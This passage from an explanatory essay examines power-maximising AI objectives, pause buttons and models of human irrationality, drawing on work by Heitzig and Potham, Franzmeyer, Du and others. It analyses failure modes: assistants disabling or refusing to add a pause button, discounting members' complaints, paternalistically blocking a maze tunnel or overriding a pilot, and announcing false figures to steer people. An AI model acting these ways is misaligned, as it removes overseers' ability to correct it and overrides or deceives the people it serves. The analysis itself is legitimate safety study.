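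The possibility of being corrupted can give an assistant a reason to keep its pause button. Suppose the member has 5 bits with a working assistant and 2 without it, and pauses it unnecessarily 20% of the time. The assistant would normally disable the button. Now suppose the assistant might be corrupted, in which case it would leave the member with 0 bits unless paused. If the member always noticed and paused it, a 0.7% chance of corruption would be enough for the assistant to keep the button. This is the most effective safeguard in these examples, but it assumes that people can recognise a corrupted assistant. The safeguard also has to be in place before the assistant is corrupted, because a corrupted assistant would not follow the calculation.

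An assistant with a wrong β_h is neither broken nor corrupted, so this safeguard doesn't correct its menus. A similar precaution would, in which the assistant treats the true value of β_h as an unknown fact about the world. If it considers 2 and 4 equally likely, its aversion to uncertainty leads it to offer ten plans. The member then gets 1.0 bits if the true value is 2 (the best possible is 1.1) and 2.9 bits if it is 4 (the best possible is 3.8). Both results are much closer to the best possible than what the member gets if the assistant settles on the wrong value. As in assistance games, the precaution works only if one of the models the AI considers is close to the truth.

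**Power as a constraint.** If an AI pursues someone's goals and uses power only as a limit, Heitzig and Potham would permit an action when expected long-term power after it is at least as high as if people's present power stayed constant. The advantage is that such an AI has no reason to search for options whose effect on power it overrates. But it uses the same human model to check the limit. Suppose the member with a true β_h of 2 currently has six plans. With the correct value, the constraint allows only a menu of six. An AI that assumes a β_h of 4 may offer anything from 6 to 478 plans, and 478 plans would leave the member with −3.2 bits of power.

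Under the constraint, an AI without a pause button is allowed to add one exactly when it would want to add one under the full objective. An AI that thinks itself very useful might therefore not add a button even if its user asks for one. If the AI already has a button that people sometimes use, the constraint forbids both keeping and removing it. Keeping it leads to some pauses and removing it takes away a choice, so either one lowers expected power below its present level. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that constraints of this general kind may be impossible to satisfy. A designer could exempt pauses from the constraint, but then a separate rule, rather than the measure of power, would protect the pause button.

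### Leaving human error out of the model

If so much depends on the model of human error, designers might do better without one. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an online essay, argues that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values. On this view, an AI can serve people's goals, whatever they are, by giving them more knowledge, health, wealth and influence, because these make almost any long-term goal easier to reach.

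In an online debate about this idea, critics pointed out that people often accept limits on their power for the sake of safety. For example, a fence at the top of the stairs keeps a child from going down. They argued that an AI needs a model of human irrationality to see the fence as a benefit, since a perfectly rational child would not fall. A defender replied that modelling irrationality is generally a mistake, and that the AI should calculate the child's power with its own better model of the world rather than the child's limited one. The AI's model predicts that the child may fall and die, which is the greatest possible loss of power, so the AI puts up the fence.

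The defender is right that the AI should not adopt the child's beliefs about stairs, but a model that predicts the fall already includes the child's mistake. Suppose the child can attain three goals without the fence and two with it, and would permanently have 0 bits of power after a fall. At γ_r = 0.99, the fence scores higher under Heitzig and Potham's objective if the chance of a fall on any day is above about 1 in 300. An AI that assumed a perfectly rational child would put that chance at zero and leave the stairs open. The defender's approach does avoid the separate task of dividing behaviour into wishes and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be done from behaviour alone.

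*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* acknowledges that some model of human limits is necessary. Anyone with an internet connection could in principle type a string of characters that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A measure of power based on the most a person's actions could achieve would count that money as already theirs. The essay concludes that a realistic measure should probably count only what a person is likely or able to do given limited computing power, which is a form of bounded rationality.

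A power-increasing agent can also be paternalistic. In an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues that the essay describes, an assistant tried to maximise the choices open to a leader in a maze without knowing what the leader wanted. A large reward lay at the end of a tunnel. When the assistant planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because someone inside a tunnel has few places to go. This kept the leader from getting what they wanted, even though the assistant did not assume that the leader was irrational. When it planned further ahead, it moved aside.

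Du and colleagues found a similar problem in *Lunar Lander*. When they gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, their assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing reduces the number of places the craft can go. Defenders of empowerment reply that the game is too short, and that an AI with a long enough horizon would value landing safely. But they accept that an AI concerned only with long-term power would always prefer saving to spending. They propose learning people's short-term wishes directly, which is value learning again and so needs a human model.

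There is also a social objection to modelling people as irrational. Behavioral Scientist's *Let's Talk Less About 'Irrationality'* argues that diagnosing irrationality in others implies that one can recognise rationality oneself, and can make their disagreement seem invalid. An assistant with a low estimate of β_h can likewise treat a member's complaint about having only six plans as another unreliable choice. The danger is greatest where the assistant also controls the pause button, because it can then both discount people's objections and stop people from acting on them. Dropping the idea of error would cause a different harm, because an assistant that assumed every choice was deliberate would offer the member hundreds of plans.

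Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant went further in 2019 and called for more work on AI systems without models of people. One attraction is that such an AI would be less able to manipulate people, because it could not predict their reactions. For instance, the assistant that announces a false figure about the weights has to predict how members will respond to it.

An AI that maximises human power cannot avoid modelling humans, because it has to predict what people would do with the options it gives them. Avoiding human models is more practical for tasks whose success does not depend on how anyone behaves, such as proving a theorem or designing a battery. The gym assistant's tasks all depend on the member's behaviour, since even a reminder is useful only if the member responds to it.
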